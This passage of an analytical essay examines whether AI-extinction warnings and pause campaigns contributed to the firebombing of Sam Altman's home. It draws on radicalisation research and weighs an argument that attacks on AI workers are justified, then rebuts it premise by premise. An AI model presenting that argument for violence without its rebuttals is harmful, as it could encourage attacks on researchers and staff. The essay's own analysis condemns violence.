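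Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who said "doomers" had helped incite the attack, seems to reject that distinction between blame and prediction. Wright quotes him calling the firebombing "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares whose title is a prediction and insults no one. If blame is what moves attackers, campaigners can drop a few words and keep their message. But if the prediction is enough to move them, it would only help if campaigners and AI companies both stopped making it.

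LeCun, by contrast, warned that talk of doom makes people feel helpless, as did François Chollet, another AI researcher. LeCun wrote that "pessimists just get depressed and give up", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He and Weiss-Blatt could both be right about different listeners. But if LeCun is right, a rise in despair about AI would not by itself show that AI workers were in more danger, since most people who despair might not act on it.

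The critics also describe their typical listener as isolated. From what is known of the two suspects who feared advanced AI, they fit that description only loosely. Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI founder suspected of threatening OpenAI's staff, had been an electrical technician and a delivery driver. He moved from Seattle to San Francisco and spent four months in a homeless shelter, according to Techdirt. He had lost the ties of an ordinary life, but he had fellow activists around him. Moreno-Gama spent time in online groups about AI risk. Lubrano told AFP that the term "lone wolf" is misleading because such people belong to a digital ecosystem.

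### Opinion and action

Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study political violence, argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations, and they picture each as a pyramid. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who don't care about a cause. Above them are sympathisers, then people who think violence for the cause is justified, and at the top the few who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and those who break the law, to terrorists. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a person's place in the opinion pyramid is a poor guide to their place in the action pyramid. Most people who justify violence never commit any, and some who do commit it joined a group for the sake of a friend or for excitement and picked up its ideas later.

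This weakens the last step of the critics' argument, from opinion to violence. A speech or an open letter can change what people think, but a campaign might persuade thousands that AI executives deserve punishment without producing one attacker. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites research that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Both are attitudes, so the association doesn't show that fear of technology leads people to commit violence. The fear may not even cause the support, since some people may be fearful and angry about many things at once.

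But the critics' argument doesn't depend on how a typical listener reacts. Suppose one person in ten million responds to a warning by attacking someone. A warning that reaches a hundred million people would then produce ten attackers, and no opinion survey would be large enough to detect them. The two-pyramid model explains why such people are rare, but it doesn't rule them out.

In 2014, McCauley and Moskalenko suggested two profiles for people who attack alone. The first is an isolated, mentally disordered person with a grievance and some experience of weapons. The second is someone who feels other people's suffering unusually strongly and thinks he is obliged to act on it. Extinction warnings might well affect the second kind of person, because if he believes them, he expects everyone he loves to die unless somebody intervenes.

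*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) quotes a line from the document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama. Its writer says that if he wants others to kill, "I must set an example and demonstrate my sincerity", which has something of this sense of duty but is also a bid for followers. Moreno-Gama's lawyer's claim that he was in a mental health crisis suggests the first profile instead, and he may have fitted both.

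His own case shows the gap between believing and acting. He made his remark about "Luigi-ing" technology executives to the hosts of the podcast *The Last Invention* months before the attack. Early in 2026 he asked on Stop AI's forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says he was told yes and stopped posting (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). So he was interested in violence before he learned that this campaign would not discuss it. But Mowshowitz says nobody knows whether campaigners' language had already changed him.

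### Does hostile talk raise violence if nobody calls for it?

People who think talk of a pause could lead to violence often speak of "stochastic terrorism", the idea that public hostility towards someone makes an attack on them more likely, although nobody can predict who will carry it out. thezvi quotes an X user who calls the idea unfalsifiable and notes that American politicians of both parties have used it against each other.

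That objection is fair when people apply the idea to one attack. After the firebombing, nearly everyone who looked for a cause named a different one. Altman pointed to an "incendiary" article, apparently a long New Yorker investigation of his honesty. Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) called that implied link unsubstantiated. Krishnan pointed to a book title. Mowshowitz guessed that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just announced and was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. All of these came before the attack, so we can't identify the cause from the timing.

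Rates of violence are easier to test, and research on other subjects gives the critics some support. In experiments published in 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe had some people read political messages with mild fighting metaphors and others read the same messages in plainer words. The metaphors raised support for political violence among people who already had aggressive personalities. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz later found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose along with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, mainly where many people used the site. The link faded during local internet outages. Their study is stronger evidence than Kalmoe's because it measured attacks rather than opinions.

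The German posts expressed hostility to a group of people. Calling AI researchers mass murderers is fairly similar, but saying that their work carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe is not, and asking for a six-month halt in training is even less similar. No comparable study of extinction warnings or pause campaigns is known. The research makes the critics' claim plausible for language that condemns AI workers, but the claim remains largely untested for language that only warns of danger or asks for a law.

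Wright separates responsibility from causation, which debates about incitement tend to merge. He thinks speakers are not morally responsible when a listener commits a crime they neither wanted nor encouraged, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he still thinks it reasonable to ask whether their words made the crime more likely, because conscientious people might then choose better words.

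### Anger that needs a visible target

Some terrorism researchers look past rhetoric to what AI does to people's lives. Their explanation, which Lubrano takes up in *A Silent Escalation*, involves three kinds of grievance:

- economic grievances, such as lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the water and power that data centres use;
- political grievances, including surveillance, automated weapons and the failure of governments to control the technology;
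- personal grievances, from the loss of a trade that gave someone an identity to the death of a child after long conversations with a chatbot.

These grievances share a feature called the accountability gap. A benefits office refuses a claim because of an algorithm that strangers designed months earlier. A worker loses his job to software, although no manager singled him out. The harm is real, but it's hard to say who caused it, so people direct their anger at whoever or whatever is visible, such as a famous chief executive, a local councillor, or a data centre. On this account, Altman was a likely target because he is the face of AI, and he would have been one even if nobody had proposed a pause.

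This explanation fits the Indianapolis shooting, where the only message was about data centres, much better than the critics' argument does. It also implies that if attackers want a representative of the system more than a particular man, they may turn to researchers and junior staff once executives are too well guarded. A security executive told AFP that demand for protection at technology companies had clearly risen in the months before April.

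Like the argument it competes with, the accountability-gap explanation doesn't account for how rare violence is. Hundreds of millions of people have these grievances and only a handful have attacked anyone, so grievance can at most be a background condition. The explanation also fits fear of extinction badly, because the feared harm has not happened yet and the companies that might cause it are easy to name. For someone with that fear, it probably matters more whether the warning seems credible and whether he thinks politics can still prevent the disaster.

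Wright emphasises politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and candidates who support it. Wright saw no reason to blame the attack more on Yudkowsky's arguments than on the impression that rich men were keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. He offers this as speculation, while Weiss-Blatt had some evidence for her account in Moreno-Gama's posts.

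### Imitation and mental illness

The killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 gave angry people an example to copy. Luigi Mangione, who is accused of the murder, became a folk hero to some of them. After the firebombing, one X user compared Moreno-Gama to Mangione and called both men heroes. Federal prosecutors alleged that in the same month a California warehouse worker, who was angry about his pay and not about AI, set fire to a distribution centre and compared what he had done to the Thompson killing.

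Imitation explains the method and the choice of a chief executive better than it explains the motive. A man who feared AI and an underpaid warehouse worker apparently took inspiration from the same crime, though each had his own motive. Publicity about earlier attacks may therefore be part of the danger to AI workers, and campaigners have little control over that publicity. Lubrano worries that the attack on Altman will inspire copycats. Mowshowitz was angry that a San Francisco newspaper printed Altman's address and a photograph of his house while reporting that someone was targeting it.

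Moreno-Gama's family and lawyer offer mental illness as the explanation. His parents said he had only recently begun to have mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. Research gives this explanation some support. In 2015 the criminologists Emily Corner and Paul Gill found that terrorists who act alone are far more likely to have a history of mental illness than members of terrorist groups, although most people with such illnesses never hurt anybody.

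An attacker's illness doesn't clear the campaigns of blame, because Weiss-Blatt's claim was about the most vulnerable people. It doesn't prove her right either, since an ill person who had never heard of AI risk might have fixated on a politician or a neighbour instead. In that case, the warnings would have changed the victim without adding to the total violence. Society would be no worse off, but AI workers would still be in more danger.

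### What a call for a pause adds

People who run AI companies were warning about the end of the world long before the pause movement began. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. He later described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us". In May 2023 he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for a pause. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 other signatories.

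These warnings reach frightened people too. According to RealClearMarkets, Moreno-Gama cited Dario Amodei's September 2025 remark that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. Amodei opposes a halt. A warning from the head of an AI company is probably more convincing than the same warning from a protester, because he knows the technology and has money to lose if people believe him.

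In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, or much higher, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described. The news would have spread even if every pause campaign had closed that summer. Abrams wants industry leaders to describe risks soberly, without apocalyptic language, but a sober statement that the chance of catastrophe is one in five would still terrify some readers.

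Calling for a pause adds to such warnings by telling people that the disaster is avoidable, and that particular companies could stop now but have chosen not to. Someone who had been resigned to the disaster now has people to blame for it, and more reason to be angry each month the companies carry on. This is the best argument for singling out pause campaigns, and it holds even if campaigners never use violent language.

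The same message also gives a frightened person something to ask for. He can write to a politician, and if he thinks a law might work, he has a reason to wait for one. This is the basis of the outlet argument. A bare warning from an executive who intends to keep building gives him nothing to ask for and no reason to wait. Moreno-Gama's case can't show which effect is stronger, because so little is known about what ideas he took from PauseAI's server.

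How much a campaign adds to the risk of violence must also depend on what it says. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 accused nobody. Yudkowsky's article warned of the death of every child and demanded that everything be shut down. Ball's phrase "the pause/stop crowd" covers a wide range of people between those two positions, most of whom have never called anyone a murderer.

On 16 April Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making models reflect human needs and values, publicly disagreed with Lehane. He thought it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they should not voice their concerns. He wrote that OpenAI's job was to earn trust by being honest about risks and supporting public oversight. After reading Lehane's full remarks, he viewed them more favourably and said Lehane had been clear that people had legitimate reasons to ask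 questions.

Wolfe allowed that "a small number of bad actors" might have encouraged the attack. Some people who want more work on AI risk also accept that words can do harm. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to the field, told The Philadelphia Inquirer it was time to think about how to stop debates over AI safety from inspiring extremist ideas. Lubrano worries that officials and companies will blame too many people. If they treat lawful critics as a security threat, he argues, they will confirm what the most radical factions already say about them.

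## Does the case for a pause imply that violence is justified?

The best-known campaigners against advanced AI condemned the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, and some people on X held the condemnation against them. They reasoned that if AI is going to kill everyone, attacking the people who build it is defence of the whole species, so anyone who rejects violence can't really believe the warning. Mowshowitz collected examples, including a user who asked the pause campaigner Holly Elmore why she didn't "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important. Another wrote that on the campaigners' own view assassinations were "clearly justified". Mowshowitz called this a trap, because it lets critics treat campaigners as dangerous if they support violence and ignore them if they reject it.

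Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Harming the people who build it would make that less likely.
3. No peaceful course of action would do better.
4. An end as good as saving humanity licenses harm to persons.
5. Therefore violence against AI workers is justified.

Critics then add that anyone who accepts the first premise and stays peaceful must be insincere, or dangerous and hiding it. But campaigners assert at most the first premise, and many people who want a pause don't assert even that. The critics supply the other three. Someone who believes that AI will kill everyone can reject any of those three without contradiction.

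Whether AI can kill everyone doesn't depend on what a listener might do after hearing the claim. Some people nonetheless argue that because it would be monstrous to conclude that violence is justified, the talk of extinction must be false, or at least nobody should be allowed to repeat it. Yudkowsky (2026) called that reasoning "deranged" in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he posted three days after the firebombing.

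By the same argument, many other views would also imply that violence is justified. Mowshowitz notes that some AI enthusiasts call anyone who delays AI a murderer, because AI might cure diseases, and that some have made threats on that basis. Yudkowsky's example is the fear of nuclear war after 1945. Many people expected that if every country got the bomb, somebody would eventually use it. They worked for an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were sincere.

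### How certain is the danger?

Nobody knows whether the first premise is true. Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found the case for extinction still open. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks the book's case into three explicit claims: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something whose side effects destroy us, and that every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer found two further assumptions that the book barely defends. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, which is frightening but far from near-certainty.

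A much smaller risk can justify caution. A reader replying to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong compared AI to a flight. If a safe trip gains 10 points and death loses 1,000, the flight is worth taking only when the chance of survival is at least about 99 per cent. By that reasoning, a person who puts the risk at 5 per cent can want a pause and still reject the first premise of the argument for violence.

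Other readers thought that whether violence is justified depends on how high the risk from AI is. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 essay for Time, wrote that at a risk of 1 per cent his proposals were deranged, while at 50 per cent or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists", a reference to the war on thinking machines in *Dune*. The behaviour of people with high estimates doesn't support this. *On AI Doom*, a newsletter essay about the April attack, compared Moreno-Gama's beliefs with those of Elon Musk, who puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent. Both men run companies that build AI. Yudkowsky is far more certain than either of them and has spent years telling people not to be violent. He compares the attacker to a parent who kills puppies because a child has cancer.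 Killing the puppies wouldn't cure the child, whether the parent was 10 per cent or 99.9 per cent sure of the diagnosis.

Confidence does matter in another way. A commenter on the Time essay argued that people who know their estimate is far from that of most experts should be wary of acting drastically on it, even after allowing for the disagreement. Otherwise, whoever is most alarmed will take drastic actions that most experts think are harmful. He thought this was much less of a problem when an alarmed person only makes recommendations to governments, because governments also hear from everybody else.

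### Would harming AI workers slow AI down?

Yudkowsky focuses mostly on the second premise. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he writes, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, so if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its share. If a researcher died before making an advance, someone else would make a different one within months. Driving a company out of one city or country would not help either, since a superintelligence built in Iceland would be just as deadly. He argues that closing 5 per cent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 per cent of humanity.

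Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that delay is worth something. One pointed out that closing Google's laboratory might gain months to pass laws or improve safety research, and another that terror can change behaviour even when it stops nothing directly. Neither was recommending an attack. Their objection is more awkward for supporters of a temporary pause than for Yudkowsky. He wants an indefinite ban and can dismiss a few months as useless, but supporters of a six-month pause must believe that six months matter.

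Supporters of a pause therefore need a different answer, which is that an attack wouldn't delay AI development. The firebombing burned part of a gate, and no company is known to have stopped any work because of it. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that year followed security incidents. The attack also gave opponents of regulation a new accusation against the campaigns. One failed attack is weak evidence, and the death of a chief executive would disrupt a company far more than damage to a gate. But the companies have other managers, thousands of staff and close competitors, so the second premise fails on the facts unless someone can explain how an attack would slow all the companies at once.

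### Does violence work better than peaceful campaigning?

Yudkowsky wrote that statistics prove nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in states with functioning police. He gave no figures, and several readers asked for them. The usual source is a data set by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Chenoweth began in 2006 believing that only armed force had produced major political change. She and Stephan then spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory.

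Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared each campaign's stated goals with its results and found that major nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They offered two main reasons for the difference. More people will join a movement that doesn't ask them to kill or be killed, and a government that shoots unarmed protesters risks outrage abroad and desertion by its own soldiers and officials. Stephan and Chenoweth also cite research by Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7 per cent of the time.

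These numbers fit the AI dispute badly. Slides from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2016), state that the project does not examine other kinds of cause, such as civil rights or opposition to war. Its definition of nonviolent resistance also leaves out lobbying and elections, which are a large part of what pause campaigners do. The comparison isn't an experiment, either. Rebels may take up arms mostly where the government is too brutal for anything else to work, which would lower the success rate of violence for reasons unrelated to tactics. Finally, none of the figures describes a man acting alone with a firebomb. Abrahms's 7 per cent comes closest, but it covers organised groups.

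Chenoweth's later essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) found that nonviolent campaigns became less effective during the 2010s, partly because governments had learned to deal with them and partly because the movements themselves had changed. According to her figures in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 per cent of violent ones. Violence has also become less effective, and nonviolent revolutions are now about four times as likely to succeed as violent ones, up from about twice as likely. Still, a reader in despair will notice that most peaceful revolutions now fail.

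One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protests, which he thought were more similar to the Altman attack than uprisings are. He was 90 per cent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 per cent confident that violent ones don't, but much less sure that violence backfires. Others doubted that anyone could know this much. One argued that successful violent movements tend to rewrite their own history, and that no journal is eager to publish a paper showing that violence works.

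A subtler argument for violence is that a radical flank might make the moderates beside it look reasonable, even if the attackers win nothing themselves. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. In the animal rights experiment, the radical version of the first group blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, it damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones at their employees' cars.

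Radical tactics slightly raised average support for the moderate group, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2, on a different scale, in the second. Each rise is about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the two groups of answers overlapped almost completely. Support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99 in the first experiment. Radical aims without radical tactics made almost no difference. Support for climate policy and willingness to eat less meat didn't change, and support for the policy matters more to a campaign for a law than the group's popularity does.

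Other research is mixed. In six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, harmful or highly disruptive protest made people identify less with the cause. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments that used invented newspaper articles about protests. In the first, about university catering in Britain (485 participants), a radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, about fracking in the United States (455 participants), its only effect was to lower support for the radicals. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in 2022 linked awareness of the protest to more support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, but the protest involved no attacks on people. A 2015 article by Chenoweth and Kurt Schock, summarized by PeaceWorker,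 examined nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that wanted to topple a government or win independence, and found that violence by an armed wing alongside them was not generally helpful.

None of the experiments involved an attempt to kill someone. Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured the result they got, because people read about the two groups in quick succession, and that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are one group. In the AI dispute, opponents began trying to do this within days of the firebombing, and the suspect's 34 messages on PauseAI's server made it easier. So the third premise is probably factually wrong too, though the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of conflict.

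The failure of peaceful campaigning would not justify violence. In 2023 Yudkowsky said that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposals and that he thought everyone would die. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* instead calls a pause "entirely achievable". Neither Yudkowsky nor PauseAI thinks that violence would work better than peaceful campaigning.

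### Harm to persons for a good end

The fourth premise is about ethics, so data cannot settle it. Mowshowitz rejects it, saying that violence against AI workers "would be immoral even if it were effective". PauseAI similarly says it avoids personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they would hurt the campaign.

Yudkowsky's essay makes fewer moral statements than either, which bothered some people who agree with him. One reader admitted that long arguments that terrorism wouldn't work make ordinary people nervous, since they expect to hear that it is wrong. A listener may wonder whether someone who argues this way would approve of violence if it did work. When people asked Yudkowsky this on Twitter, he said he would not, and linked to an older essay of his arguing that among humans the ends don't justify the means. Mowshowitz explains the emphasis more simply, saying that nearly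 everyone already agrees that murder is wrong, so people argue about whether it would work, which isn't obvious.

Few people hold that force is never right. One LessWrong commenter observed that some people applaud those who tried to assassinate Hitler but think it would be horrible to assassinate Vladimir Putin. But the usual case for defending others by force requires an imminent threat, no other way to stop it, and a good chance that force will work. An attack on an AI researcher does not clearly meet any of these conditions. The researcher may sincerely believe that his work makes people safer, other researchers would carry on without him, and laws and elections are still available. The guard at Altman's house had even less to do with the supposed threat. The premise as critics state it, without these conditions, would let anyone kill anyone for a large enough imagined benefit, which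 hardly any moral tradition accepts. A version that includes the conditions depends on the second and third premises, which are weak.

### The rogue data centre

Critics can point to one text in which a leading campaigner seems to accept force for a good end. In the Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train any model and to track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers in the agreement to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

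Some readers took this for a call to bomb data centres, or even to use nuclear weapons on them. Futurism summarised Yudkowsky's remedy as shutting AI down, in the magazine's words, "by any means necessary". He replied within days on Twitter, in posts that a LessWrong user copied into *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He said he had meant a conventional strike by governments, which might provoke nuclear retaliation, and that he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. In 2026 he added that Time had given him one day to write the piece.

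Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by whether people can predict and avoid it. A tax law rests on force, because someone who refuses to pay and then resists arrest may get shot. But the law is public and comes from a few known authorities, and anyone can stay safe by paying. People can't predict or avoid violence from a stranger who has decided by himself who deserves to die. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same law against building superintelligence as everyone else, and to fear no other violence, "nor fire in the night". He also sees a practical difference, because he thinks only force that applies everywhere could stop the technology, and only states acting together could apply it.

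This answers the charge that he incited private violence, but several objections survive it:

- The strike would fall on countries that had never signed the treaty, while treaties normally bind only their members. Yudkowsky conceded that this was "extraordinary" and cited Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981.
- Iraq had no nuclear weapons. One commenter, who put the risk from AI below 20 per cent, thought that bombing Chinese data centres would be suicidal. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that Yudkowsky asked readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his plan might cause.
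- People killed by an airstrike are just as dead as people killed by a terrorist. A German reader wrote that her country's history had left her unable to find legality reassuring in itself. A Russian reader said that laws in his country exist so that everyone breaks them, which leaves nobody able to avoid the state's violence by obeying.

The first two objections are to a foreign policy. They are good reasons to reject the proposal, but someone can accept them and still want a pause, since a voluntary halt or an ordinary statute needs no airstrikes. The last objection is harder to dismiss, because Yudkowsky does accept that states may kill people to prevent extinction, and a reader who distrusts his own government may not see why only states should have that permission. One commenter on the clarifications wrote that Yudkowsky had not advocated violence but was "dancing fairly close to the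 line". The same thread contains a warning against universal rules about nonviolence, on the grounds that "violent activity may be rational" for someone who thinks doom likely and expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very soon.

### Someone who isn't weighing the odds

That last remark treats violence as a question of odds, but people closer to violence may not be weighing outcomes at all. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the comparison with puppies would mean nothing to an attacker, because puppies have no connection with cancer, whereas Altman does help to drive the race. He suggested a closer comparison would be someone who bombs nuclear power stations to prevent cancer. Another reader wondered if the firebombing was meant to signal conviction. The document police say they found on Moreno-Gama fits this reading because it expresses a wish to demonstrate sincerity, and an argument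 about the supply of chips won't stop someone with that motive.

The critics' argument does harm because it implies that only violence would prove a believer sincere. Mowshowitz quotes one X user who called peaceful believers "cowards" who will not do what they think is necessary. Yudkowsky addressed part of his essay to impressionable young people who might see such posts. He wrote that the people taunting them expect violence to help the taunters' own side, and would be afraid to provoke it if they thought it could stop AI. A reader later pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky had quoted was a joke by someone who agreed with him. A frightened 20-year-old could take such a post seriously too.

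Stop AI says it had already given Moreno-Gama a short version of the rebuttal by telling him that it banned talk of violence. If his lawyer is right that he was psychotic by April, a better argument would probably have made no difference by then. Someone less ill might be restrained better by a flat rule from a person they trust than by Yudkowsky's long essay, because they can't get around the rule by deciding that their own case is an exception.

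## How might a pause, or a campaign for one, lower the risk?

Advocates of a pause, like their critics, have in mind someone who has heard that AI may kill everyone, believes it, and wants to do something. They argue that a campaign can give him letters to write, demonstrations to attend, and friends who would be horrified if he began to talk about firebombs. If politicians then show some sign of responding, he has less reason to think that only violence will work. This outlet argument combines a claim about groups with a claim about governments, and the evidence about governments is better.

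### What a group can offer

After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, PauseAI wrote that "when people are genuinely afraid for their future, they look for ways to act." Its leaders say their protests, petitions and public education turn this fear into peaceful politics, and that the alternative is desperate people acting alone. In a separate essay, PauseAI acknowledged that some people who fear AI have lost faith in democracy. To give them hope, it said some decision makers had already taken a stand after hearing from constituents who support the campaign.

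How much a campaign helps a frightened person depends on how involved he is. Someone who goes to weekly meetings has company and people who would notice a change in him. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man charged with the firebombing, only occasionally exchanged messages on PauseAI's server. The argument that a campaign gives frightened people an outlet is therefore most plausible for active members, and most people who worry about AI will never be active in any group.

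Stop AI offers more dramatic protest than petitions. Goldman describes how, in November 2025, a member of the group's legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. That embarrassed him without hurting him, and it might satisfy people who find petitions feeble. But the group's aims are harder to achieve than a six-month halt. After the threat to OpenAI's staff that month, Stop AI said it wanted "a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence", in a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Its members may have to wait much longer than supporters of a six-month halt for any sign that their work has made a difference.

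People inside the companies may need an outlet too. In *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2026) considers a researcher who believes he has helped build something catastrophic and that no institution will correct it in time. There is no documented case of such a person planning violence, but he would have access and technical skill that outsiders lack. The employees' statement of July 2026 gave people with these fears a lawful way to voice them, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed that one of them could reach millions of readers by leaving.

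### What a government can offer

Lubrano warns that ignored concerns can feed extremism. In remarks to The Guardian quoted in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, he said that if the authorities are too busy or indifferent to regulate, "then people affected are going to take action". He also argues that people harmed by new technology deserve a say in how it develops, which would be a reason to talk to peaceful campaigners even if doing so had no effect on violence.

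Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, explains the danger by what he calls the tempo problem. Legislatures, courts and retraining schemes need years to adapt to a new technology, while AI products reach millions of people within months. Someone harmed in the meantime looks for redress, finds none, and concludes that no lawful remedy is available. He considers that conclusion the most consistent precondition for grievance to turn into violence.

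A pause campaign may make both the danger and a lawful remedy seem more real to someone who fears extinction from AI. This helps explain why critics can expect a campaign to raise the risk of violence while campaigners expect the same campaign to lower it.

A pause in force would ease the tempo problem more directly than a campaign could, because legislators would have some months in which the most capable models were not improving. The people most likely to be relieved are those who fear what the next models might do, the same people critics of the campaigns worry about.

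The history of nuclear power offers some support. Veilleux-Lepage cites the sociologist Dieter Rucht, who compared anti-nuclear movements and found that governments that talked to their opponents early and made some concessions avoided the worst escalation. France took a different approach in 1977, when police at a protest against the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100. Some protesters who had been peaceful then turned to sabotage. But governments may have found it easier to negotiate where opponents were milder to begin with, and Rucht's comparison cannot rule this out.

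### The effect of calling AI inevitable

At a George Washington University event covered by The National, Veilleux-Lepage blamed "AI evangelism" for some of the extremism. He said that when executives present AI as both inevitable and disruptive, they can create desperation among the people extremists can most easily recruit. On this view, promises that AI will transform everything may do as much harm as predictions of extinction.

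Compact's *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* likewise linked the attack on Altman's home to a widespread feeling that AI had become unstoppable. The essay recalls the disagreement between Frantz Fanon and Hannah Arendt over violence in the 1960s. Arendt thought that power comes from people acting together, and that people who are losing power are tempted to use violence. If she was right, a campaign that lets frightened people act together makes violence less tempting.

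One objection to the claim about inevitability is that a person who believes nothing can stop AI has no reason to attack anyone to stop it. That person might still attack out of revenge, or might give up, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects pessimists to do. The more dangerous belief is that no law will stop AI but one determined person could. Talk of inevitability encourages people to think that no law will work, but they have to conclude on their own that one person could succeed.

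No known study has tested whether such talk makes people more willing to accept violence, so the claim rests on expert judgement. If the claim is correct, PauseAI does some good just by insisting that a pause is achievable. Executives who call a pause impossible may do some harm, even when they want stricter safety rules. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called a pause "infeasible" but proposed laws to limit the pace of development, so his readers still had something to ask for.

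### Anger and the belief that government listens

The best evidence for the claim about governments comes from a survey that was not about AI. In *Fueling the fire*, Turner, Reinhart, Carnahan and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,713 American adults over eight weeks, with new participants throughout, ending three weeks after the November 2024 presidential election. The researchers suspected that the link between anger and support for violence depended on external political efficacy, the belief that the government listens to people like oneself.

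Participants rated from 0 to 100 how angry and how mad they felt about the election season. They also said whether people like them had any say in what the government does, and whether officials cared what they thought. The researchers then measured support for three kinds of behaviour:

- undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party or refusing to accept a result;
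- partisan violence, which included harassing opponents online and sending threatening messages to party leaders;
- political violence in general, including the view that violence is an acceptable way to disagree with the government.

In *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026), support for all three rose steadily with anger among people who thought the government ignored them. Among people who thought the government listened, moderate anger went with slightly more support, but extreme anger did not. Turner and her colleagues suggest that people who feel heard see high stakes as a reason to put more effort into using the political system. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why support was higher with moderate anger than with extreme anger. Another team should repeat the study before anyone relies on that part of the result.

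The study's abstract describes the pattern but gives no effect sizes. Turner told Dolan that tolerance for violence was very low in the sample, and she defended the findings partly by arguing that even modest shifts matter in a large population. Both remarks suggest that the differences were small.

Each person answered only once, so the survey cannot show cause and effect. Feeling ignored may make angry people more tolerant of violence, or people who already like the idea of violence may be more cynical about government. The survey also measured opinions rather than acts. But its questions about harassment and threatening messages resemble some of what AI companies reported in the summer of 2026, so the results are probably more relevant to threats than to firebombs.

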